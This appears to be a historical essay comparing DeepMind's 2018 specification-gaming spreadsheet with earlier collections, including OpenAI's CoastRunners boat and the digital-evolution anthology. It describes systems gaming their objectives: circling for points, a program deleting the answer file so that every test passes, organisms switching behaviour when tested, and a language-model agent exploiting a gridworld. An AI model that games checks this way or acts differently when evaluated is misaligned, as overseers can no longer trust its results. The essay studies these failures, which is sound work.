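# DeepMind's 2018 list of specification gaming examples compared with the other collections of its time

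## What is being judged: the 2018 list, its author and DeepMind

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Researchers who train AI systems often run into it, and for years they shared examples by word of mouth. From about 2015, several people published collections of them. One of the best known is a spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, opened to the public on 2 April 2018. Many of its entries came from earlier collections. The questions are therefore what the spreadsheet added, and how much of the credit belongs to Krakovna, to the people whose lists she drew on, and to DeepMind.

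### Scores and what they leave out

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number, and changes its behaviour to receive higher numbers later. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a simple one for a task called Reacher, in which a simulated arm with two segments must bring its tip to a target. The reward depends on the distance from tip to target, with a small penalty for effort. Designers can use a sparse reward, given only at the goal, or a shaped reward, which rises as the agent gets closer. Shaping often makes learning much easier, but it also rewards behaviour other than reaching the goal. Irpan, who was working on robotics at the time, warns that the reward function has to capture exactly what the designer wants, because agents tend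 to overfit to whatever it does capture.

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, make randomly changed copies of them, and let those that score better on a fitness function reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a horse breeder who pairs the fastest animals. Its example is a legged robot that should acquire a stable walk. An intuitive fitness function is the distance the robot covers before it falls, so the algorithm breeds from the controllers that got furthest. But a controller that threw the robot forward in one great leap might score very well without producing the walk the researcher wanted.

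Economists had already noticed the same difficulty in people. Goodhart's law, as usually worded, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist at the Bank of England, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. A measure may track a goal well enough until people are rewarded for raising it. They then look for the easiest way to raise it, which may have little to do with the goal. A reader commenting on Armstrong's *Examples of AI's behaving badly* (2015), an early collection, told the story of a bounty on dead cobras in British India that led people to farm cobras. The reader conceded that the evidence for this is thin, and better for a similar scheme with rats in Hanoi. Reward and fitness functions are targets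 from the start. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want an agent to do, so they use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point each time the scanner at the loading bay registers a parcel. The owner wants parcels loaded onto lorries, but the robot spends all day carrying the same parcel past the scanner. This is specification gaming, because the robot earns an excellent score while the lorries leave empty. If the robot dropped half its parcels, it would just be bad at the job. If it got into the computer and typed in a higher score, most researchers would call that reward tampering, which means interfering with how the reward is computed or delivered. "Reward hacking" is an older and now more common name for much the same thing as specification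 gaming, though people use it mainly for agents that learn from reward.

Krakovna called the category of specification gaming "somewhat vague" and said she had in mind behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Irpan describes a failure that this excludes. A simulated two-legged runner, rewarded for its forward speed, ended up travelling on its back. He guesses that falling forward earned more than standing still early in training, and that the agent never learned to run from there. Running properly would have earned more, so the agent was not exploiting the reward function. Irpan thinks such failures are much more common than reward hacking. If he is right, even a complete list of specification gaming would cover a small part of what goes wrong in training, and its length would not measure how often agents fail.

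### The post, the spreadsheet and the 2020 article

The list known as DeepMind's 2018 catalogue is a post on a personal blog with a spreadsheet attached. The bibliographic record for Krakovna (2018), *Specification gaming examples in AI*, lists the place of publication as "Victoria Krakovna's Blog" and the date as 2 April 2018. Krakovna also posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who worry about risks from AI write. The text, a copy of which is in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, is three paragraphs long, plus acknowledgements. Krakovna defines the term, gives OpenAI's boat race as the classic case, and complains mildly that the known examples are "scattered across several lists", three of which she links to. The two most important links are to a spreadsheet, her "master list", and to a form through which anybody could submit a case she had missed.

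The spreadsheet started with 30 examples. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated public copy (the "saved copy"), preserves its layout and has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Each row gives a title, a one- or two-sentence description, the original work's authors and title with a link, a video or image where one exists, and usually the name of whoever supplied the case. Readers can therefore trace a case to the original work and often see whose list it passed through.

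DeepMind published its own article, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), on 21 April 2020, two years after the list. It has nine authors, with Krakovna first and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, last. The article has professional figures and animated clips, and it mostly explains why designers misstate objectives and why the problem may get worse as agents get better at finding unintended solutions. Krakovna later commented under the LessWrong copy that the audience was machine-learning researchers and that the article was not meant to introduce novel concepts.

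In 2018 Krakovna wrote "I have put together a master list". In the 2020 DeepMind post, the nine authors wrote "we have collected around 60 examples so far", and they credited existing lists and contributions from the AI community in general terms, without naming the compilers. A reader who started with the 2020 post would reasonably assume that the list had been a DeepMind project from the start. "The DeepMind list" is still a handy name for the spreadsheet, as long as it isn't taken to settle who deserves the credit.

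### Krakovna's position in April 2018

When Krakovna launched the list in April 2018, she worked for DeepMind and was also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. In November 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) listed her as an author with DeepMind as her affiliation. Late in 2018, Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* described her as "a researcher on Google's DeepMind AI project". According to the institute's undated profile, *Victoria Krakovna*, she is one of its co-founders and joined DeepMind's safety team after finishing her doctorate.

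Her paid work was close to the subject of the list. The gridworlds are small test environments for learning agents, and "reward gaming" is one of the problems they illustrate. Each environment has a second score, hidden from the agent, which measures whether the agent behaved as the designers intended, so the designers can see when this score differs from the visible reward. A collection of real cases would be useful to anyone building such tests, and the list plausibly grew out of this work or at least alongside it.

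It is plausible, but not established, that the list was a DeepMind project. The blog post doesn't mention DeepMind, except in a later update that points to the 2020 article. Neither the post nor the article states whether Krakovna compiled the list in working hours or whether anyone at the company asked her to. Her choice of a personal blog is only weak evidence that the project was private, because the safety team didn't have a blog yet. The team's blog started that September, when Krakovna, writing on LessWrong as Vika, announced its first post in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018).

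People who mentioned the list usually credited her by name. Kotaku's reporter wrote of "her growing collection". Stuart Armstrong added a note to his later post on the subject, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, that "Vika is now maintaining a centralized list". The speaker's biography in Tufts University's *Paradigms of AI alignment* describes her as "often best known" for the database. These mentions are good evidence of her reputation, but they don't reliably show who did the work. Kotaku's reporter, for instance, wrote that she spent months collecting the examples, but she thanked others for much of that work, including Irpan, Lehman, Catherine Olsson and Gwern Branwen, and credited Peter Vamplew with help on the descriptions.

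The list, Krakovna's work on it and DeepMind's backing are best judged separately, because a judgement about one does not carry over to the others. The list can be very useful even if Krakovna found few of the cases herself. She can deserve credit for choosing, rewriting and maintaining entries even if DeepMind did nothing except employ her. DeepMind might have contributed mainly through its name, which lends weight to a list however little time the company spent on it, or through the 2020 article, which it clearly did support.

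### The collections to compare

Two more sources belong beside those already mentioned, which are Armstrong's 2015 post, OpenAI's boat-race post, Irpan's essay and the paper by Lehman and colleagues (the anthology, from here on). One is *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer. It investigates a much-repeated story about a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had picked up on the weather or the time of day. The essay concludes that this probably never happened, and recommends using real examples instead. Its section of such examples is one of the lists Krakovna linked to. Gwern's *'NN' directory* dates the essay to 2011, but Gwern revises essays over many years, so that date doesn't show when the list was written. The other source is *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018), a web page from AI Impacts, a research group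 that studies the future of AI.

| Date | Collection | Author | Host | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | *Examples of AI's behaving badly* | Stuart Armstrong | LessWrong | Short list, with more cases in readers' comments |
| 21 December 2016 | OpenAI's boat-race post | Jack Clark, Dario Amodei | OpenAI's website | One case in detail |
| 11 February 2018 | AI Impacts' page | No named author | AI Impacts' website | List, "highly incomplete" by its own description |
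| 14 February 2018 | Irpan's essay | Alex Irpan | Personal blog | Examples inside a longer argument |
| March 2018 | The anthology | Lehman and colleagues | Preprint; journal *Artificial Life* in 2020 | 32 anecdotes from researchers |
| By April 2018 | *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* | Gwern Branwen | Personal website | Section of an essay |
| 2 April 2018 | The DeepMind list | Krakovna | Personal blog and LessWrong | Spreadsheet with a submission form |
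| 21 April 2020 | The 2020 DeepMind post | Krakovna and colleagues | DeepMind's website | Explanatory article with selected cases |

AI Impacts, Irpan, Lehman and colleagues, and Krakovna all published within about seven weeks in early 2018. Krakovna published last, so the idea of collecting such cases was not her contribution.

The compilers also had different aims. Irpan was explaining why reinforcement learning so often disappoints people who try it. Lehman and colleagues set out to show that digital evolution is as inventive as biological evolution, and much of their collection doesn't involve badly stated objectives. AI Impacts included unexpected solutions of every kind, even those that were simply good. Armstrong's purpose was closest to Krakovna's. He wanted examples "to motivate thought" on how AI might misbehave, but his list was short and included other kinds of failure. Krakovna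 restricted hers to specification gaming and said she intended it to be comprehensive and up to date.

### What the list may have added

The list could have been better than the other collections in its curation, its framing or its reach. Curation is the compiler's work of finding cases, deciding which ones fit the definition, putting them into a common format with a link to the original, and adding new ones as they appear. A sceptic can check this work by following the entries back to their sources. Framing is the name and explanation given to the examples. Krakovna used a single term for agents that exploit a reward function and evolutionary algorithms that exploit a fitness function, which can help people see two literatures as one problem or can blur differences that matter. Reach is how many people came across the list, who they were, and whether they did anything with it. A collection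 might do well on one of these and badly on another. The anthology, for example, had first-hand accounts from the researchers involved, which no spreadsheet compiled from other people's lists could match.

Any assessment has to start with the other collections, beginning with OpenAI's boat race, then the anthology and the smaller lists, because nobody can say what Krakovna added without knowing what was already available. It then makes sense to trace the entries to their sources to see how much of the content was new, compare the names and explanations, and measure how widely each collection spread. The hardest step is to estimate what would have existed if Krakovna had never made the list, or had made it while working elsewhere. This has to come last because it draws on all the earlier steps.

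## OpenAI's boat race: what one documented example did

In December 2016, OpenAI published a short article with a video of a computer-game boat driving in circles, repeatedly catching fire and never finishing its race. The boat became a favourite example among researchers who worried about badly stated objectives, well before Krakovna started her spreadsheet.

### The experiment

OpenAI was testing Universe, its software for training and evaluating AI agents, on games including CoastRunners, in which the player races a boat round a course against other boats. Players score by hitting targets laid out along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. Most people still take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the others.

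OpenAI assumed that this score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. The assumption was reasonable, since a person who races along the route will hit targets on the way. But the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing the circle to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored more than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent more than human players.

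The article gives few details of the experiment. Clark and Amodei reported no raw scores, and they didn't say how many agents they trained, how many of those found the lagoon, or who the human players were. The 20 percent figure is good evidence that circling scored well, but it isn't a careful measurement.

### When circling beats racing

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each target is worth 100 points, a boat hits 40 of them in a normal race, and crossing the finish line ends the game. Racing then earns 4,000 points. A boat that never crosses the line can keep playing for three minutes. It needs 20 seconds to reach the lagoon, scores nothing on the way, and then earns 300 points for every 10-second circle. In the remaining 160 seconds it completes 16 circles and earns 4,800 points, 20 percent more than it would by racing.

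Circling scores more than racing once the number of circles times the points per circle exceeds the points for a whole race plus any bonus for finishing, which happens here on the fourteenth circle. If the targets took 15 seconds to reappear, the boat would fit in only 10 circles and earn 3,000 points, so an agent that maximised its score would race. A 1,000-point bonus for finishing would also make racing better, by 5,000 points to 4,800, but ten more seconds of play would put circling ahead again.

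Small details of the game can therefore determine whether the same agent looks sensible or absurd. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) raises the question of whether the agent in the real game would have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had had no lagoon. OpenAI's article doesn't settle this, because Clark and Amodei described only one layout.

### The remedies and their limits

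Besides more careful design of reward functions, Clark and Amodei suggested that agents could learn from demonstrations. An agent that imitates people doesn't need a written reward function, and it would try to finish the course because the vast majority of people would. They also suggested human feedback, in which a person rates the agent's attempts or even shares control with it, and thought a very small amount might have stopped the circling. Their other idea was transfer learning, which uses what an agent has learned on some tasks to help with a new one. An agent trained on many similar games might infer that racing games are usually about finishing, and give this more weight than one game's odd scoring rule.

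Clark and Amodei admitted that these methods might have shortcomings. With transfer learning, an agent that has played many games in which the penalty for leaving the road is small might wrongly conclude that the penalty is also small where the stakes are higher. If a neural network infers the rewards, it may also assign high ones to peculiar situations that correspond to no sensible goal. Clark and Amodei did not report testing any of these remedies on the boat.

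Within six months, OpenAI and DeepMind built a system together to test human feedback properly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives much the same motive as the boat-race article, that using a simple proxy for a complex goal is dangerous. A person repeatedly picks the better of two short clips of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network called the reward predictor learns what to reward from these choices. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that about 900 pieces of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The system also became superhuman at a driving game, but did not work at all on a couple of other games.

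Learning a reward predictor from human feedback, one of the remedies proposed for the boat race, could also be gamed. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the predictor had to guess the reward in situations nobody had judged. An agent playing Pong, a simple tennis game, then learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of trying to win the point. That agent has its own row in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the saved copy of the DeepMind list.

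### How the boat travelled before April 2018

Reward hacking was already a research topic when OpenAI filmed the boat. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., June 2016) described a hypothetical agent that finds a bug in its reward function and uses it to get an extremely high reward. The paper also argued that the problem may be deep and general, because instances had turned up in so many different domains. The boat was easier for researchers to cite because it was a filmed event that they could describe in one sentence.

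In 2017 Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues used the boat as their first example in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They distinguished the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. On the lagoon circuit the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. They then proved that if any reward might be corrupt in any way, every agent's worst-case loss of true reward, compared with an agent that knew everything, is at least half of the largest possible loss. The boat example motivates the theorem, but the proof does not depend on it.

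Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues used the boat in the same way later that year in *Inverse Reward Design*. They put it beside a textbook example of reward hacking, a vacuum cleaner that ejects collected dust so that it can collect more. They proposed that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and tested this in a simulated landscape with lava.

In November 2017, Leike and colleagues on DeepMind's safety team included a version of the boat race in their gridworlds. The agent moves around a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. It loses 1 point per step and earns 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of the arrow. An episode lasts 100 steps. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures its clockwise movement minus any counterclockwise movement.

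A lap takes eight steps and passes four arrows, so the agent earns 12 points and loses 8. It gets the same visible reward by stepping on and off a single arrow square four times, which also takes eight steps. In CoastRunners, by contrast, circling earned more points than racing. Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, and both learned to step back and forth, perhaps because a routine that uses two squares is easier to learn than one that uses eight.

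DeepMind's announcement of this work, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017), described three of the other environments rather than the boat race. But Krakovna had by then co-written two papers that used the boat race, so she already knew the case when she listed it. Its row in the saved copy is a single sentence with links to the video and to OpenAI's article. The row added no evidence, but it made both sources easier to find.

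### What the retellings changed

In the 2020 DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues used the boat to illustrate poorly designed reward shaping, saying the agent received "a shaping reward" whenever it hit one of the green blocks. By OpenAI's account, however, the team used the score that came with the game, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. It didn't add a reward for hitting targets to help the agent learn.

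A shaping reward is added to the reward for the final outcome, and a method called potential-based shaping does this without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives every position a value, such as its distance along the track, and the agent gains reward when that value rises and loses reward when it falls. Ignoring the discounting of later rewards, a boat that returns to where it started has gained no net shaping reward, so circling doesn't help it. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat gains reward every time it hits a target and never loses any of it.

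The two accounts suggest different lessons. If OpenAI had added a faulty shaping reward, it could have redesigned or removed it and kept the reward for finishing. In OpenAI's own account, there was no separate reward for finishing. The team's mistake was to trust a convenient score that somebody else had designed for another purpose. Knowing the mathematics of shaping doesn't prevent that mistake unless people first notice that the score is a poor proxy.

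DeepMind's description has some basis, since the game's makers presumably placed targets along the route to draw players round it, which is roughly what shaping does. It also fits the gridworld version, where DeepMind's researchers wrote the reward themselves and noted that it was not potential-based. The 2020 wording may have come from there. The boat race is specification gaming on either account, so the difference matters mainly to someone who wants to know what went wrong at OpenAI. A better example of shaping on DeepMind's list dates from 1998, when Randlov and Alstrom rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal.

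Many of the other changes affect only incidental details. A preview copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* calls CoastRunners "a plane racing game". Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), an exercise for students, correctly identifies the reward as the game's built-in score but calls this browser game an Atari game. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, the boat collects "powerups". Even Clark, one of the original authors, replaced the three targets with a single high-score barrel in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025).

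A commentary from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, explains the circling differently, attributing it to the fact that CoastRunners "doesn't require the player to cross the finish line to win". OpenAI didn't report this, and if it were true, the agent might have been winning. Everitt and colleagues wrote instead that the agent lost every race. OpenAI didn't report that either, although it's a fair inference about a boat that never finishes.

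### What one case can and cannot do

The boat example is easy to remember because anyone can see what is wrong without training. Clark recalled Amodei saying "I love this boat" and "It explains the safety problem" when he found the behaviour. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the boat as its first example of specification gaming.

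Readers can also partly check the example against the original article and video, which expose the errors in the retellings. The video shows that the behaviour happened, but readers have to trust OpenAI for the scores, and the official entry in the AI Incident Database is based only on OpenAI's own report. DeepMind's version is easier to check because the code is public and other researchers can run it. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) still uses this version, and notes that an agent trained only on the visible reward discovers the exploit by itself.

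One case can't show how common the problem is. OpenAI published the boat example because it was surprising, and would not have written an article about an agent that finished the race. Later researchers found similar loops in other games. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) mentions Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, in which agents circled for a small repeated reward. These reports show that CoastRunners was not unique, but calculating a rate requires counting the attempts as well as the failures. *BAITBENCH* (2026) does this by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and running each agent on 180 of these tasks. The resulting rate applies to tasks with planted shortcuts and may not carry over to ordinary work.

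The boat example also can't be used to rebut the objection that OpenAI should just close the loophole, because the objection is right for this one game. If the targets stopped reappearing, or if finishing earned a large enough bonus, circling would no longer be the best strategy. Stating the goal explicitly can also help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that exploited DeepMind's boat race and had a hidden score of −9.06. When the researchers told it to complete laps, its score rose to 21.96. A version of the model built to reason at length scored 48.42 without any description of the task. Some of the remaining gap may reflect poor navigation, since language models in the same tests also had trouble navigating the grid.

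All these repairs require someone to notice the loophole first. OpenAI's researchers knew a lot about reward hacking and still missed this one until they watched the agent. Dozens of cases from different designers, tasks and algorithms are much harder to dismiss as an oversight than this single example.

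## The digital-evolution anthology: how it was gathered and what it holds

Researchers in digital evolution run evolution inside computers, either to solve engineering problems or to study evolution itself. They knew dozens of surprising cases before 2018, but mostly shared them in the lab, at conferences or as light relief in talks. The anthology published a selection of these stories about three weeks before Krakovna opened her spreadsheet.

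### Ninety submissions, fifty authors

Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, both then at Uber's AI laboratory, and Dusan Misevic, at a research centre in Paris, organised the anthology. Lehman and colleagues trace the idea to a suggestion that Elizabeth Ostrowski made in a laboratory at Michigan State University more than ten years earlier. Following a method that Tim Taylor had tried on a review of artificial life on the web, they sent an open call to digital-evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions, chose a "greatest hits" collection, and made everyone behind a chosen submission a co-author. The preprint has 50 authors and the journal version 53.

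Because of this rule, nearly every story has an author who took part in the experiment. Karl Sims, for example, whose simulated creatures of 1994 are among the best known in the field, is one of the authors. Academics also value authorship of a journal article more than a name in a spreadsheet column, which may help explain why established researchers wrote up old embarrassments.

Lehman and colleagues call the collection "fact-checked" in the abstract but don't describe how they checked it. Many of the stories are backed by a published paper. Others seem to depend on what the people involved remember. In one of these, from a 1997 class competition in Texas, a program won at five-in-a-row by making moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory. First-hand testimony is still better than hearsay, especially for details that never reached a paper. The organisers also give no criteria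 for choosing among the 90 submissions, so readers can't infer from the selection which kinds of surprise are most common.

### How many anecdotes there are

Lehman and colleagues give the number of anecdotes as 27 in the first version of the preprint, dated 9 March 2018, and as 32 in the journal version of 2020. But the preprint has 25 titled entries and the journal version has 27, several of which contain more than one story. Splitting the journal's entries into separate stories gives nearly forty, so the figure of 32 must come from some count in between. In the preprint, Lehman and colleagues also promise an example about random number generators, but the example never appears, which suggests that they cut at least one entry late.

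Krakovna almost certainly had the shorter version of the preprint when she launched her list. Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* (2018) dates the second version to 29 March. A blogger who published a summary of Lehman and colleagues the next day still counted 27 anecdotes.

Between the preprint and the journal version, the organisers added two entries, one on an algorithm that exploited two bugs in the Atari game Q\*bert and one on evolved programs that fill up with useless code. They also made the language more sober. They renamed the category "selection gone wild" to "misspecified fitness functions", and changed the statement that one researcher "won the fight against these clever organisms" to say that he "found a successful fix".

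### Four categories, of which two concern specification gaming

After collecting the stories, Lehman and colleagues sorted them into what they describe as rough clusters. One cluster, misspecified fitness functions, consists of scores that rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted. Another, unintended debugging, covers cases where evolution exploits a software or hardware fault that the researcher didn't know about. In one such case, a program for stopping aircraft on a carrier produced forces so large that they overflowed to zero in the simulator, which therefore recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

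The other two categories contain successes. The first, exceeding expectations, covers legitimate solutions that the researchers had not considered or had thought impossible, and the second, convergence with biology, covers results that resemble something in nature. In Tom Ray's Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, parasites appeared the first time it ran without crashing. They were programs that had lost their own copying code and ran their neighbours' instead.

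The table counts titled entries, and its last column gives the number that are clearly specification gaming.

| Category | Preprint, March 2018 | Journal, 2020 | Clear specification gaming in the journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unintended debugging | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Exceeded expectations | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Convergence with biology | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 27 | 10 |

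Two other entries are arguable. One, under unintended debugging, describes a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had disabled. The arm struck a box in a way that forced the gripper open, and the gripper then closed on the box. This defeated the point of disabling the gripper, but the arm did move the box, which was the task. The other entry, under exceeded expectations, describes a six-legged robot. The researchers measured how much it used each leg by how often that foot touched the ground, and they assumed that it couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground. It flipped over and walked on its elbows. The measure didn't capture how the robot was using its legs, but the researchers wanted many different ways of walking, and this was another one.

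Between ten and twelve of the 27 entries are specification gaming. The ten clear entries contain about eighteen stories, because the one on program repair has three and the one on lenses also covers carbon atoms and underground rock. The number of stories is therefore a better measure than the number of entries when comparing the anthology's size with the number of rows in a spreadsheet. Krakovna drew on the anthology for her list, but most of its 27 entries would not have fitted her definition.

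### Three cases and their repairs

Peter Krcah used a simulator to breed creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that didn't move. If a jumper's weight is evenly spread, its centre of gravity starts at 7.5 cm and peaks at about 14.5 cm. A motionless tower 30 cm tall scores higher because its centre of gravity is at 15 cm.

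Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. A tower now earned nothing, because its bottom block stayed on the ground. But some creatures in the next experiments scored nearly ten times better than before, and when Krcah watched them, he saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. A longer pole carries the foot higher, so the new score again rewarded tall bodies rather than jumping.

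Lehman and colleagues don't report a fix for this second exploit, but they describe how Sims dealt with a similar problem, in which walking creatures gained speed by falling over. He let each creature settle before scoring its movement. That might not have helped Krcah, since a well-balanced pole could stand through the settling period and kick afterwards.

The second case comes from GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. Its fitness function is usually the number of tests that a changed program passes. In a keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) described tests that gave a program a higher score the more closely its output file matched a file of trusted answers. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, but inspection showed that they were still broken. One candidate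 had deleted the trusted answers when it ran. With nothing left to compare, the test function gave a perfect score to that candidate and all the others.

Deleting the answers interferes with how the score is computed, so this case is closer to reward tampering than the jumping creatures are. Lehman and colleagues classify both as cases of misspecified fitness functions. For this and two other GenProg stories, they say only that the researchers changed the fitness function or forbade certain behaviour, and eventually got working repairs. Weimer was more specific about another of the three, in which GenProg "repaired" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list. More tests led to a better repair. He also suggested checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass any given test.

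The anthology's first-hand accounts are strong evidence that the strange behaviour happened, but weaker evidence that the researchers fully fixed it. In 2015, other researchers re-examined the repairs that GenProg's developers had reported and found that some of the tests checked only whether the program finished with an exit code of 0, so a repair could pass even if the program's output was wrong.

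Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small self-copying programs, cope with high mutation rates. Organisms could perform tasks that made their code run faster, which let them copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to exclude this advantage and see only how well they withstood harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent did, he removed it.

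Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed the test and copied quickly afterwards. They didn't need to understand the test, because it eliminated faster mutants except those with a mutation that happened to switch off copying there.

Ofria first tried giving the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because some organisms now performed the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of looking slow when tested, and if it passed, it could then copy itself faster than its parent. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment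 and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors, so there was no separate test in which an organism could behave differently.

The journal's category label doesn't quite fit this story, because Ofria misspecified a filter. He had not written a fitness function for a goal he wanted the organisms to reach; they multiplied according to how fast they copied themselves. The vaguer label "selection gone wild" fit the case better, though it is less informative to a newcomer.

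Krcah's and Ofria's stories both include a first fix that failed. The DeepMind list describes each example in one or two sentences, which is enough to explain the exploit but seldom the attempts to stop it. The anthology's longer accounts are more useful for judging whether a better scoring rule would solve the problem.

### What the anthology was for

The organisers' first aim was to save the stories. They describe word of mouth as "prone to error and outright loss", and warn that researchers forget stories or retire without writing them down. They say journals hadn't preserved the stories because surprise is subjective, the odd result usually had nothing to do with the question under study, and papers by convention present the successful experiment as if there had been no others.

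Their second purpose was to persuade biologists. Lehman and colleagues complain that people dismiss digital evolution as "only a simulation". Lehman's group regards it as real evolution in a different medium, arguing that any system with copying, variation and selection evolves, whether its genes are made of DNA or computer code. The stories of parasites, duplicated genomes, shrunken useless limbs and ingenious solutions all support this argument, which is why more than half of the anthology has nothing to do with faulty objectives.

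The anecdotes show that digital evolution can surprise the people who program it, and that it sometimes produces what biologists see in nature. Lehman and colleagues also conclude from the number and variety of the anecdotes that surprise is common, which is less convincing. A request for surprising stories will bring in such stories even if most experiments are uneventful. Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would be a better test.

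The third purpose was to warn practitioners, and it grew between the two versions. The preprint mentions useful lessons in its introduction, but the journal version adds a long paragraph of advice. It says researchers should doubt their ability to write a sound fitness function and expect to revise it several times. They should also search each design for exploits, as an opponent would, and regularly watch what their simulated solutions do instead of trusting the numbers. Krcah's toppling poles are a good reason to follow that last piece of advice.

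AI safety comes late in both versions and doesn't appear in the abstract. In the preprint it is the second of three paragraphs in the discussion, where Lehman and colleagues call it a "nascent" field. In the journal it is the fourth of five. They say there that the misspecified fitness functions give safety researchers more concrete examples of how hard it is to predict what an incentive will encourage. They also suggest that digital evolution could help train people who design rewards, since experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what will go wrong. Even so, experienced researchers still get comical results in a new simulator.

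The journal version adds terms from the AI safety field, including "reward hacking" and "AI alignment" (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). It also cites a paper on side effects that Krakovna co-wrote, but not her list, which had been public for about two years by then. The anthology's organisers knew it was useful to people worried about AI, but they mainly had other readers in mind and left it to others to pick out the third that was relevant to those concerns.

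### Was it the first collection?

Both versions include the sentence "To our knowledge, no collection of such anecdotes has been published before." In context, "such anecdotes" means stories from digital evolution, told by the researchers who were there. The claim would be wrong if it covered misbehaving AI in general, because Armstrong had already listed cases in a 2015 post, and AI Impacts and Irpan had published their collections a few weeks before the preprint. None of those three collections consisted of researchers' own stories from digital evolution.

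Weimer's 2013 keynote is a more awkward precedent. He told an audience of software engineers about at least eight mishaps with GenProg, including the deleted answers, the empty list, and programs that slept forever to stay within a limit on computing time. Another program it produced emailed the developers so often that Amazon warned them about spam. The talk was a first-hand collection from digital evolution, and the organisers knew of it, since Weimer is a co-author of the anthology, which cites the paper that accompanied his talk. But all his cases came from one tool, and he told them as part of a longer argument about program repair.

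Individual stories had also appeared in print before. Sims had warned in 1994 that simulated creatures could gain speed by falling over. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that some results were already published, and claim novelty only for bringing them together. That narrow claim holds up, since nobody seems to have gathered first-hand stories from across the field before. It doesn't establish that the anthology came before the lists that AI researchers and their readers were keeping.

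### A finished article against an open list

Because the anthology was published in a journal, its text is stable and named people are responsible for each story. Readers can use its long bibliography to compare many of the anecdotes with the original papers. Peer review probably improved the explanations, but reviewers could hardly verify what happened in a Texas classroom in 1997, so the anthology's reliability depends more on the first-hand accounts than on the review.

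The drawback was that the collection stopped growing. The anthology gained two titled entries between March 2018 and its publication in the journal, while Krakovna's spreadsheet went from 30 examples to around 60 over about the same period. Anyone could send her a new case through the form, but a researcher who missed the call on the mailing lists had no similar way to add one to the published article. Krakovna could also replace a dead link at any time, whereas nobody can change the shortened web addresses that the published article gives for its videos.

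Space was also limited, and Lehman and colleagues thank the people whose anecdotes they were unable to include. An open list would have had room for all of the 90 submissions that fitted its definition, with a line or two for each.

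## Lists kept by individual writers and small groups before April 2018

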